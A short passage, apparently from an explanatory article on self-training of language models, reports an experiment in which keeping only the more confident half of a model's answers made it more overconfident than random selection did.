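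Selecting answers by the model's own confidence has a similar problem. In a single run, Sumit and colleagues kept only the more confident half of each round's answers. The model became more overconfident than when it trained on a random half.
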